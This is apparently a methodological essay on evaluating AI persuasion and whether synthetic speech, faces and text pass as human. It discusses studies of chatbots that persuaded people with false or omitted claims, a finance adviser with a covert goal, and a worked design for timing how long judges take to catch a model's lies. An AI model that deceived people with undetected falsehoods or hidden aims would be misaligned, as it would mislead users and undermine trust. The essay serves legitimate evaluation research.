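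The chatbots replied to what each person said and typically wrote 614 words in the first experiment, while a 45-second advertisement has room for only about 110 at an ordinary speaking pace. The comparison is useful to a campaign that could get voters to sit through either, but it doesn't show whether the chatbots argued better than the people in the video or just at greater length.

### Matching length and delay

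Engineers compare audio systems at equal loudness because listeners often prefer the louder of two clips, even when it is no better otherwise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar control to the length and speed of messages.

First, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, argued in text chats with members of the British public. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned bonuses for performing well. AI models argued for the same policies with other participants, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody was told whether their partner was human. The AI models moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did on a scale from 0 to 100.

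Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, reviewed how much each of their conversations had changed people's views, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still had a 4.1-point advantage over them.

But the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore tested a constrained version with a target of about 51 words and a delay of about 92 seconds. The delay was easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably follow instructions about length. Each day, the researchers reset the requested length to bring the overall average back to the target:

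new target = (debaters' average − p × AI's average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the AI has averaged 57 words after half the conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 57)/0.5, or 45 words. In the end, the constrained AI averaged 55 words, compared with 59 for the coached debaters.

The constrained AI no longer had a lead over the coached human debaters. Its advantage was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. It was still about as persuasive as the debaters, who moved people 9.7 points more than the control conversation did.

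The match was not exact, because conversations with the constrained AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with the coached debaters averaged 4.7. The AI therefore probably wrote about a quarter more words per conversation. If the researchers had matched total words, the debaters might have been slightly more persuasive. The constraint also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, which could itself have affected persuasion. The researchers changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

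Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

The tie with the debaters suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. They made fewer than half as many claims as the constrained AI but were just as persuasive. Chen and colleagues also found no overall benefit from telling models to rely on information. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

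Loudness does not indicate the quality of a codec, but length and speed are part of what makes a chatbot persuasive in practice. A scammer or a campaign would have no reason to slow it down. Researchers should let a deployed system write as it normally does if they want to know how much influence it could have, but match the length if they want to know whether it argues better than a person. Hackenburg and colleagues did both, so their results are easier to interpret than a single comparison would be.

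### Real donations and fading effects

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour with real money. Participants who had just earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. The researchers did not constrain the length or speed of the AI's replies, so this result does not show that it would raise more than the canvassers under matched conditions.

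Most of the effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A test that measures belief only at the end of a conversation can therefore greatly overstate lasting influence, though repeated conversations might sustain it.

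### Does the voice need matching too?

Researchers studying spoken persuasion may need to match other features. In an experiment published in the scientific journal *PNAS*, about 4,300 American adults spoke live by phone with AI callers about government spending on defence or on aid to the poor. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive*, reports that the caller's apparent gender made no meaningful difference to persuasion. The topic and the listener mattered more. Opinions on defence changed more than opinions on aid, and women were generally more willing than men to change their views.

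With human callers, it would be almost impossible to isolate the effect of the voice, because men and women may also choose different words and arguments. The researchers gave every AI caller the same prompt and randomly assigned only the voice. The callers' wording could still vary because they responded to what people said, but any systematic difference in wording would have had to come from people's reactions to the voice.

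A finding of no average difference can hide effects that depend on the message. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, reports penalties for female-sounding callers who took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but no such penalty for male-sounding callers. A test that gave one model a male voice and another a female voice could therefore mislead on some topics.

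Timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices of the same pitch and loudness, may matter more. The University of Cincinnati's *How AI voice cloning, similar voices increase persuasion* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun and colleagues that covered more than 7,000 pitches to investors on a television show, over 2,000 crowdfunding campaigns, and four experiments with advertisements. Speakers whose timbre resembled the listener's were more persuasive. The simplest precaution when comparing two models is to give both the same set of voices and assign the voices at random.

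### Ceilings on belief scales

Someone who starts at 85 on a scale from 0 to 100 can rise by only 15 points. Suppose an AI would move a person 20 points and a debater would move the same person 12. The AI leads by 8 points if the person starts at 40, but by only 3 if the person starts at 85, because the scale limits its effect to 15.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the distribution of starting attitudes, and 3.7 points among those three-quarters of the way up. They suggest that part of the difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to move further towards agreement. These people may also know most of the arguments already, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the lack of room explains.

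Random assignment puts similar numbers of people near the top of the scale in every group, so a ceiling usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller rather than creating a false one. A false difference is more likely in comparisons between topics. A model may seem more persuasive on immigration than on health only because people began with lower scores on immigration and had more room to move up.

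Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing statements on which people's beliefs have room to move. They can run a pilot and drop statements that most people already support, or have the model argue against each person's existing view, as Chen and colleagues did in their second experiment. The result then applies to people who disagree, who may respond differently from people who are neutral or already sympathetic. If researchers select people with extreme views, some will drift back towards the middle even without hearing the model's arguments, so the control group must meet the same criteria.

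Another approach is to measure movement relative to the room left on the scale. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened only if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone at 60 had to reach 80, while someone at 85 had to reach 92.5. This rule can detect strengthening in people who start near the top, but it also counts very small movements there. A change from 98 to 99 counts as strengthening, although it may only reflect imprecise use of the slider.

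Researchers can also account for the limits of the scale in the analysis. A Tobit model treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more" and estimates how far people would have moved on a longer scale. Another option is to convert scores to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale, so that a move from 85 to 90 counts slightly more than a move from 50 to 60 (0.46 against 0.41). A score of exactly 100 would become infinite, so it has to be adjusted first. Hackenburg and colleagues used a linear model that adjusts for each person's starting attitude but not for the limits of the scale.

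If researchers can still choose their items, items with headroom are a better option than modelling the bounds. When two people both answer 100, no model can recover which of them was more convinced, and a Tobit estimate depends on an assumption about how opinions are distributed beyond the ends of the scale. Modelling the bounds is most useful for checking data that have already been collected. If analyses with and without modelled bounds disagree about which system is more persuasive, the ceiling is probably affecting the result.

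### When persuasion is evidence of deception

A person who changes her mind after learning something true has been persuaded but not deceived. Persuasive techniques are also common in ordinary, helpful answers. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, though they didn't measure anyone's beliefs. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which hardly anyone would call deceptive.

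Many of the factual claims that persuade people are false. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on a 2025 study of voters, notes that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, but that some of this information was untrue. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Undetected falsehoods can therefore contribute to persuasion, but the size of a change in belief doesn't show how much they contributed.

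It is easier to tell whether a model has misled people when the question has a known answer. If a model moves people away from the truth about whether a medicine works, it has misled them, though perhaps by mistake. The question of whether to raise the minimum wage has no agreed answer, so a 14-point shift could come from good evidence, invented evidence or a moral argument.

For such topics, researchers could randomly assign people to a model that may say anything or to the same model with a fact-checker that blocks false claims. If the unrestricted version moves people 12 points and the restricted one 9, false claims probably account for about 3 points. The two versions should make the same number of claims, or the difference may come from how many claims people heard. AIhub quotes one of the researchers behind the voter study as saying that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission",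 so even the 9 points might not be honest persuasion. Researchers could tell people afterwards what the model left out and measure their beliefs again to see how much of the change depended on the omission.

A model can also deceive people about its purpose while saying only true things about the subject. The chatbot in the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues had a covert goal, but participants tended to agree that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. Their average rating was 3.8 out of 5 for each version. Many of them had apparently formed a false belief about their adviser, and checking its claims about the funds would not have revealed this.

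## What fails as systems become indistinguishable from humans

Tests that ask people to tell a machine from a person, or to rate how human each sounds, become less informative as the gap closes, though persuasion experiments still work just as well. Scores cluster at the top of the scale, and the remaining difference becomes too small to detect with the number of trials. The human recording may no longer score highest. An average near chance can also hide a few judges who can still tell human from machine, or a few items on which the difference is still detectable.

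### Scores crowd at the top

*NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen et al., 2022) compared four existing synthesisers with LJSpeech recordings, using 50 sentences and 20 judges. When judges rated clips one at a time, the recordings scored 4.52 out of 5 and VITS, one of the four synthesisers, scored 4.49, a gap chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). When judges compared the two versions of each sentence directly, on a scale from −3 to +3, VITS scored 0.19 points below the recordings, a gap chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003).

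A listener who has given a good clip a 5, the top mark, cannot rate a better one higher. In a direct comparison, the listener instead says which clip is better and by how much. *VITS2* (2023), a paper on the successor to VITS, reports that the new system led VITS by only 0.09 points in single ratings, but by 0.20 (± 0.11) in direct comparisons.

Tests of intelligibility saturated earlier. According to King, four systems were as intelligible as recorded speech by the 2020 Blizzard Challenge. Researchers have responded by making the tests harder. The 2023 challenge tested in several stages to separate the best systems, and some researchers now choose sentences containing words such as "bass", whose pronunciation depends on their meaning. Leaving out very poor systems also helps.

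### Small differences need many trials

Suppose judges hear a real clip and a fake one and pick the real one. If their true accuracy is p, the number of independent trials needed to show that they are not guessing is roughly

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

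These figures assume independent verdicts. If each judge gives m verdicts, the required number of verdicts rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, called the design effect, where r is the correlation between verdicts from the same judge. With 20 verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the test needs nearly twice as many verdicts.

| True accuracy | Independent trials | Verdicts at 20 per judge | Judges |
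|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 370 | 19 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,520 | 76 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,560 | 478 |

Asking each judge for more verdicts is a poor substitute for recruiting more judges. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* (2026), 21 raters chose between human and AI titles for 50 papers, giving 1,049 verdicts. If verdicts from the same rater had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect was 3.45 and the verdicts were equivalent to about 300 independent ones. The raters favoured the AI title 61.8% of the time, a lead that remained significant after the researchers allowed for differences between raters. A lead of two or three points would probably not have been significant.

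Adding listeners does not make up for a test with only a few sentences, because those sentences may happen to suit the synthesiser.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

Tan and colleagues define human-level quality as the absence of a statistically significant difference between a system's scores and those of human recordings. A small test can easily produce that result even when a difference exists. If judges' true accuracy is 55%, a test with 100 trials will fail to find a significant difference more than four times in five. An insensitive test can also miss a difference. VITS would qualify as human-level on its single ratings, but not on the direct comparisons.

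The researchers partly guard against this by requiring direct comparisons, at least 50 sentences, more than 20 native speakers as judges, and an average difference close to zero. But they don't specify how close to zero the difference must be.

An equivalence test can show that judges' accuracy is close to chance. The laboratory sets margins in advance, say 45% and 55%, and runs two one-sided tests to rule out a true accuracy of 45% or lower and one of 55% or higher. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval entirely between the margins. The lower margin matters because judges who are reliably wrong can also detect a difference. For example, judges chose the persona version of GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so their accuracy was only 27%.

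If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of independent trials needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 sets the 5% level for each one-sided test. The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the result can miss on either side, so the 20% risk of failure is split equally between the two sides. With 860 trials, the 90% interval is about ±2.8 points, and the observed accuracy has to fall between 47.8% and 52.2%.

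With few trials, the interval is too wide to fit between the margins, so a laboratory can no longer pass by running a small test. Choosing the margins still requires judgement. If judges' true accuracy is 52%, the system will pass this test a little more than half the time. Margins of 48% and 52% would be stricter but require about 5,350 trials.

A large test can show both a significant difference and equivalence. If judges are right in 5,200 of 10,000 independent trials, they are clearly better than guessing, but the 90% interval for their accuracy runs only from 51.2% to 52.8%. Whether such a small ability matters depends on how the system will be used.

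### Parity claims in speech synthesis

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams announced that their synthesisers had matched human speech. The table shows direct comparisons for three of these systems. A positive score means listeners preferred the synthesiser.

| System | Recordings | Score against recordings | Scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech | LJSpeech | −0.01 | −3 to +3 | 0.69 |
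| StyleTTS 2 | LJSpeech | +0.28 | −6 to +6 | 0.02 |
| StyleTTS 2 | VCTK | −0.02 | −6 to +6 | 0.63 |
| VALL-E 2 | LibriSpeech | +0.03 | −3 to +3 | none given |

None of these results comes with an equivalence test, but NaturalSpeech's can be checked roughly. The p-values for the four older systems in the same paper imply a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05 points. With an error of 0.05, the 90% interval would run from about −0.09 to +0.07. If the same 20 judges compared all 50 sentences, and each judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the interval would widen to about −0.16 to +0.14.

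A margin of 55% has no exact equivalent on this scale. In the Tamil blind pairs from the MANGO study, a lead of 0.24 points corresponded to preferences of 54% to 41%, so five percentage points might equal a little under 0.2 points. By that conversion, NaturalSpeech would narrowly pass. But the judges left out recordings with strange rhythms. With those included, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 points above the recordings, and its widened interval would extend past the upper margin.

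*StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023) claimed human-level performance on VCTK, a collection of speakers with various accents, because the difference between its synthetic speech and human recordings was not significant. The paper's other comparisons on VCTK imply a standard error of about 0.17, which gives a 90% interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.3. The result is therefore compatible with a difference as large as the 0.28 reported as significant on LJSpeech.

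Li and colleagues also found that StyleTTS 2 beat NaturalSpeech by 1.07 points but the recordings by only 0.28. This would put NaturalSpeech about 0.8 points below the recordings, which does not fit the earlier verdict of parity. The reason is unclear, but the studies used different listeners, and Li and colleagues got their NaturalSpeech clips from its developers because the system was not public.

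*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that imitates a speaker from a short sample. The paper defines parity as scoring above the recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. This is an odd standard, because a perfect imitation would score below the recordings on any one measure about half the time by chance. The paper gives no confidence interval for the system's naturalness lead of 0.033. If all 20 listeners judged all 40 test sentences, the lead amounts to a net 26 points over 800 comparisons. A variant of the system scored −0.167.

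King objects that the claim of parity rests on other teams' scores from many different listening tests, which cannot validly be compared. That is a fair criticism of the paper's opening chart, which ranks VALL-E 2 against earlier systems. But Chen and colleagues also ran their own comparisons with recordings, so the objection does not refute the claim. Their similarity ratings are stronger evidence against parity, because on VCTK, with a ten-second sample of the speaker, the main version of VALL-E 2 scored 3.95 and the real recordings scored 4.74.

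Meanwhile, researchers began to accept larger gaps as parity. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) treats a deficit of 0.04 as "on par", and *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024) does the same with 0.08. These tolerances may be reasonable, but the test is weak if researchers choose the margin after seeing the result.

In all these comparisons, listeners said which clip sounded better, not which one was real. A listener who recognises the synthesiser every time, but prefers it as often as the recording, produces an average of zero. The comparisons therefore could not show that the systems were indistinguishable from people, even with thousands of trials.

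Some newer voices have a better claim than these older systems to being indistinguishable from humans. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners which voices were real, and their d-prime of 0.10 for clones corresponds to an accuracy of about 52%. With 80 verdicts from each of 50 listeners and a within-judge correlation of 0.02, the 90% interval would run from about 50% to 54%, inside the margins. Ivory and colleagues tested the same clones on 172 younger listeners, who first heard labelled examples and practised with feedback. Their 54% accuracy would give an interval of about 52.7% to 55.3%, which extends just outside the margins. The same clones could therefore pass with one group and fail with another.

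Both studies used single sentences that people had read aloud. King, in his November 2026 revision, says that current systems can sound very natural but are less predictable and less stable than older ones. Some still misread abbreviations, and some drift from one speaker's identity to another. Conversation is harder than reading aloud. *Human or Machine?* tested systems from 2025, and listeners took the best spoken-dialogue system for a person in only 31% of trials. In 2026, one can reasonably claim parity for some cloned voices reading short sentences to ordinary listeners, but there is no good evidence for it in speech generally.

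### When the human is no longer the best item

Most listening tests treat human speech as the upper limit. StyleTTS 2 broke that assumption by scoring higher than the human recordings in LJSpeech, but Li and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the recordings are fragments of audiobooks, a problem King also points to. Li and colleagues also suggest that listeners may rate human speech lower because it naturally varies more than the synthesiser's.

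Similarity ratings can also go wrong, with a system scoring higher than the real speaker. On LibriSpeech, listeners rated VALL-E 2's speech 4.61 for resemblance to a sample of a speaker's voice, and rated another recording of the same speaker only 4.13. A system that copies the sample's mood and background sound can seem closer to it than another recording of the speaker does.

People sometimes judge machine output to be more human than the real thing, an effect called hyperrealism, and faces are the best-known case. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025) cites several studies in which people rated AI faces as more realistic than photographs of real people. One explanation, from Miller and colleagues, is that AI faces look more average and familiar and are less memorable, and people mistake these qualities for signs of a real face.

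The effect doesn't appear with every generator. Ivory and colleagues used faces from a diffusion model, whereas much of the earlier work used generative adversarial networks, an older method. Their participants judged the real faces to be real more often than the AI ones, though they had first seen labelled examples of both, which may have helped.

Lavan and colleagues looked for hyperrealism in voices but did not find it. Listeners rated the clones about as real as the human voices, not more real. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have made the human voices sound less human. Listeners also rated the AI voices as more dominant, so they responded to some difference, even though it barely helped them identify the clones.

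*The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* (2025), a study of mindfulness recordings, reports that people often mistook unlabelled AI voices for human ones. It suggests that a calm synthetic voice suits that setting and may seem more human there. If so, a test with neutral sentences could understate how well the same voice passes for human in settings that suit it.

Studies of writing need to separate whether readers prefer a text from whether it passes as human. *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, a 2026 article from the German news agency dpa, describes research from Cambridge University Press in which people liked AI work if they thought a person had written it. This effect comes from belief about the author and does not establish that the AI stories seemed more human than those by people. For poems, *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial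 intelligence?* (2024) cites studies in which judges were sometimes highly confident but did little better than chance, which is evidence of confusion rather than of a preference for the machine.

Careless human writing can also make a machine look good. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), people rated the AI's text higher in three of ten pairs, and in those pairs the human text was informal, with typing errors and incomplete sentences. A machine that scores higher than such a text may only be better at spelling. Using several human writers or speakers, and publishing how much their scores vary, would help show whether the machine did better than people in general or only better than one weak example.

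### What the average hides

In that questionnaire study, six of the ten pairs showed no difference in quality, while the AI did better in three and the human did better in one. An average across the pairs could mislead readers by suggesting a general advantage for the AI, when most pairs showed none.

Judges also differ, so an average preference can describe none of them well. In the study of scientific titles, the average preference for the AI's titles was 61.8%, but this combines 16 raters who mostly preferred the AI's titles with five who mostly preferred the human ones.

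An accuracy of 50% can be just as misleading. If half the judges are right 60% of the time and the other half 40%, they average 50%, the same as if they were guessing, although every judge is responding to a real difference. The correlation between verdicts from the same judge, scored as right or wrong, would be 0.04, whereas it would be zero if all the judges were guessing and the clips were in random order. A laboratory should therefore check this correlation before it concludes that nobody can tell the difference.

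Finding a few skilled judges takes two rounds. Suppose that 10 of 100 judges can identify the real clip 80% of the time and the other 90 are guessing. The average accuracy is 53%, close enough to chance for many people to dismiss it. After 20 trials each, about eight of the skilled judges and about two of the guessers will have at least 15 correct answers. The laboratory has to retest all ten on new clips to tell ability from luck. Clips need a second round too. If most judges got a clip right, it may have an audible flaw, or the judges may have guessed luckily. Testing the clip on new judges can show which.

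### What a saturated test still supports

Even when judges do no better than chance, their results give a lower bound on the risk to similar people in similar conditions. Lavan and colleagues made voice clones with a commercial tool and about four minutes of recordings from each speaker. Listeners accepted about 58% of the clones as human, even though they knew some of the voices were artificial. Anyone with the same tool could probably fool similar listeners at least as often, and unsuspecting listeners more often. The bound does not apply to a different kind of judge, such as a mother who knows her son's voice.

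A test can't rank the systems that have saturated it. Suppose judges score 50% on ten-second clips from each of two synthesisers. One synthesiser might still fool them after ten minutes of conversation, while they might detect the other within the first minute. The scores on the clips would be the same, and they would stay the same if next year's versions of both were much better.

A score of 50% from untrained listeners also cannot be used to predict how better-equipped judges will do. A trained listener or an automatic detector may separate clips that sound identical to everyone in the test. One synthesiser may leave traces that a detector finds easily and another may leave hardly any, even though untrained listeners score 50% on both.

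## Varying the difficulty: a worked test design

Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, keep scores from hitting a ceiling by changing how hard the task is. They fix an accuracy, such as 75%, find the difficulty at which judges reach it, and report that difficulty as the result. Two synthesisers that both get the top score on a test using ten-second clips may get different scores with this method.

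### From accuracy to a threshold

The psychometric function describes how accuracy rises as the task gets easier:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

Here x is the ease of the task, such as the length of the clip, and F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The guess rate, γ, is the accuracy of a judge who perceives nothing, which is 0.5 when there are two clips to choose from. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials that judges get wrong however easy the task is, because they get distracted or press the wrong button. If λ is 0.04, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 73% when F(x) is 0.5, and it never exceeds 96%.

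Researchers who ignore lapses can misplace the threshold. A few slips on very long clips make the fitted curve too shallow, as if those clips were still difficult. If λ were 0.3, accuracy would level off at 70%, so judges would not reach 75% at any clip length.

A staircase finds a threshold without measuring the whole curve. Under the two-down, one-up rule, the clip gets shorter after two correct answers in a row and longer after any mistake. Suppose each step halves or doubles the length. A judge starts at 8 seconds and gets two right, then two right at 4 seconds and one wrong at 2. Back at 4 seconds, she gets one right and one wrong, so she returns to 8. She then gets two right at 8 seconds, two right at 4 and one wrong at 2. Her staircase has changed direction at 2, 8 and 2 seconds. Averaging the last two turning points on a logarithmic scale gives a threshold estimate of √(8 × 2), or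 4 seconds. A real test would run longer and discard the first few turning points.

The staircase settles where a step in either direction is equally likely. If the judge's accuracy is p, the chance of two correct answers in a row is p². At the settling point p² = 0.5, so p is about 70.7%. A judge who is guessing gets two in a row right a quarter of the time, so her staircase climbs to the longest clip available and stays near it.

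### Timed glances at generated faces

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) applied a staircase to AI-generated images. Paid online judges saw a real or generated image for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, followed by patterns of visual noise that stopped them from processing an afterimage. They then said whether the image was real and learned whether they were right. Correct answers shortened the next exposure and mistakes lengthened it. Each judge saw three blocks of 150 images, starting at 500 milliseconds, and the score was the most frequent exposure time, averaged over the blocks.

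On small pictures of celebrities' faces, StyleGAN, then a leading image generator, scored 439 milliseconds, and the older ProGAN scored 364. Judges recognised the output of two weaker systems so easily that both scored about the 100-millisecond minimum, where the test could not separate them.

A second version removed the time limit and reported the percentage of images that judges got wrong. It ranked the systems in the same order and separated the two weak ones, at 10.0% and 3.8%. It took each judge ten minutes instead of an hour and cost about $60 per system instead of $360. For these images, the staircase therefore added little to what the cheaper test provided.

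The StyleGAN result also casts doubt on what the staircase measured. With unlimited time, judges were wrong about 50.7% of the images, no better than guessing. Yet Zhou and colleagues interpret 439 milliseconds as the exposure judges needed to classify the images accurately. The timed version used different people, who had feedback on hundreds of images and may have learned what to look for. But the procedure is unclear. Zhou and colleagues say they aimed for 75% accuracy, which would follow from shortening the exposure by 10 milliseconds after a correct answer and lengthening it by 30 after a mistake. They report these two numbers the other way round, which would balance at 25% accuracy, well below guessing. This may only be a slip in the text. Even with the steps the right way round, the exposure for a judge who was guessing would rise by an average of 10 milliseconds per image and reach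 the maximum after about 50 images, so a score of 439 is hard to explain without some learning.

Picture size may be another way to vary the difficulty. Judges' error rate for StyleGAN was 50.7% on faces 64 pixels wide but 27.6% on faces 1,024 pixels wide, perhaps because flaws are harder to see in small pictures. The two sets came from different collections of photographs, so size may not explain the whole gap.

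Zhou and colleagues planned to extend the benchmark to text, music and video, and warned that text would need much longer exposures. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) presented the benchmark again two years later, still with four collections of images and six image generators. Deception research has made little use of staircases. Jones and Bergen varied the time available in their Turing tests, but they used only two lengths, 5 and 15 minutes, and the models partly differed between them.

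### Retesting the leaders and choosing harder material

Speech researchers have found other ways to recover differences near the ceiling. *The Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a main task in which 18 teams built a French voice from 51 hours of one woman's recordings. The organisers' slides, *Le Challenge Blizzard 2023* (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), describe a two-stage test of these voices. In the first stage, 361 listeners rated the 18 entries, two baseline systems and natural speech on an ordinary five-point scale. The organisers then clustered systems with similar ratings. The three entries in the top cluster went on to a MUSHRA test with natural speech and one of the baselines.

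The second stage showed a large gap between Microsoft's entry and natural speech that was barely visible in the five-point ratings. It also reversed the order of the entries in second and third place. But some of the gap may come from the screening of listeners, because the organisers excluded anyone whose average score for the hidden natural recording was below 80. This removed 16 of 63 people. Some of them may have been careless, but others may have found the synthetic speech about as good as the natural recording. Speech experts also ranked the systems differently from other listeners in this stage, so the results of a finer test may depend more on who takes it.

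A laboratory with twenty models could borrow this approach by giving them all a short, cheap test of deceptiveness and retesting the few that fool the most judges. It should report only the retest result for those few, because some will have reached the retest through luck.

The organisers also chose sentences on which the systems' outputs differed most, according to an automatic measure. This makes a test more sensitive, but the results exaggerate the differences people would notice in ordinary use.

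A homograph test targeted a known weakness more directly. The French word "but" sounds different when it means "drank" and when it means "aim", so a synthesiser must use context to pronounce it correctly. Listeners heard a synthetic sentence and two recordings of the word alone, and chose the recording that matched, without judging whether the pronunciation was right. The organisers used the majority's choice to decide whether it was correct, and added listeners until agreement was high enough. They scored each sentence only as correct or incorrect, so the result did not depend on anyone's idea of naturalness.

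Difficult material must still be realistic. King criticises another team's set of "100 hard sentences" because its odd combinations of words would rarely occur in practice. He prefers a set that tests compound nouns, foreign words, questions and other features in plausible sentences. In a deception test, the equivalent might be questions whose honest answers contain figures that must add up, if a pilot had shown that the model's lies often fail on such questions. A high score would then mean that judges can catch that kind of lie, which may be rare in ordinary conversations.

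### A complete test of undetected falsehood

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much checking people need to recognise lies told by each of two models. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researchers write 200 factual questions. For each question, they choose one true and one false answering claim that a pilot group finds about equally surprising. Each model then writes two answers to every question, one arguing for each claim. Both models defend the same false claims, so any difference between the models comes from how they present those claims. Each judge sees only one answer to any question.

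The answers must also match in length. In *RogueAI*, the truthful chatbot averaged 75.1 words per answer and the deceptive one 70.7, and even that small gap helped a word-count rule identify the liar. The researchers could ask each model for several versions of every answer and keep the true and false versions closest in length. Trimming the longer answer would be worse because it might remove the detail that would have exposed the lie.

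The hidden references are each model's own true answers and true answers by a person, and the anchor is a clumsy deceiver.

Each of the 800 judges sees 12 answers. Ten come from the models, one from each model at each of five checking times (30 seconds and 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes). The other two come from the honest person and the clumsy deceiver, and judges get one minute to check each. Judges can search the web but can't use AI-written summaries, and they earn a bonus for correct verdicts. The page accepts a verdict only when the time is up, so the researchers control how long each judge has. Checking takes each judge 33 minutes, which the researchers split into two sessions to limit fatigue.

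The instructions say that about half of the answers are false. Zhou and colleagues told their judges the true share because online workers discuss tasks on forums and would have found it out anyway, at different times. Telling all the judges up front gives them the same starting point.

Fixed checking times suit this test better than a staircase, which adjusts the time according to whether each verdict is right. With a staircase, a judge who called every answer false would appear highly skilled during a run of lies. Fixed times also show the whole curve of accuracy against checking time, including any part where more checking doesn't help.

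### Two models with the same fooling rate

The test produces about 400 verdicts on true answers and 400 on false ones for each model at each checking time.

| Checking time | Model A: lies accepted | Model A: truths rejected | Model A: d-prime | Model B: lies accepted | Model B: truths rejected | Model B: d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 48% | 36% | 0.41 | 44% | 50% | 0.15 |
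| 1 minute | 40% | 30% | 0.78 | 41% | 47% | 0.30 |
| 2 minutes | 31% | 24% | 1.20 | 38% | 43% | 0.48 |
| 4 minutes | 22% | 18% | 1.69 | 33% | 37% | 0.77 |
| 8 minutes | 15% | 13% | 2.16 | 26% | 29% | 1.20 |

If the laboratory had allowed only one minute, it would have reported fooling rates of 40% and 41% and concluded that the models were equally deceptive. The calculation for one minute shows why that would be wrong:

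Model A: d-prime = z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 + 0.524 ≈ 0.78, and c = −(0.253 − 0.524)/2 ≈ +0.14

Model B: d-prime = z(0.59) − z(0.47) = 0.228 + 0.075 ≈ 0.30, and c = −(0.228 − 0.075)/2 ≈ −0.08

Judges are much worse at telling lies from truths in model B's answers than in model A's. They reject about as many of model B's lies only because they are more suspicious of everything it writes. They reject 47% of model B's true answers, compared with 30% of model A's and an assumed 29% of the honest person's. If developers gave model B a more trustworthy style that moved the criterion to +0.14 without changing d-prime, its fooling rate at one minute would rise to about 49%.

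The laboratory defines the detection threshold as the time judges need to reach a d-prime of 1, where an unbiased judge is right 69% of the time. For model A, d-prime rises from 0.78 at one minute to 1.20 at two minutes, so it reaches 1 about (1 − 0.78)/(1.20 − 0.78) = 0.52 of the way through that step. Each step in the table doubles the time, so the threshold is 1 × 2^0.52, or about 1.4 minutes. For model B, the same calculation between four and eight minutes gives 4 × 2^0.54, or about 5.8 minutes. Judges therefore need about four times as long to detect model B's lies as model A's.

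If the verdicts were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 1.2 to 1.8 minutes for model A and 4.7 to 7.2 minutes for model B. The real intervals would be wider, because verdicts from the same judge or on the same question are correlated. The researchers can estimate these wider intervals by repeatedly resampling judges and questions and recalculating the thresholds each time.

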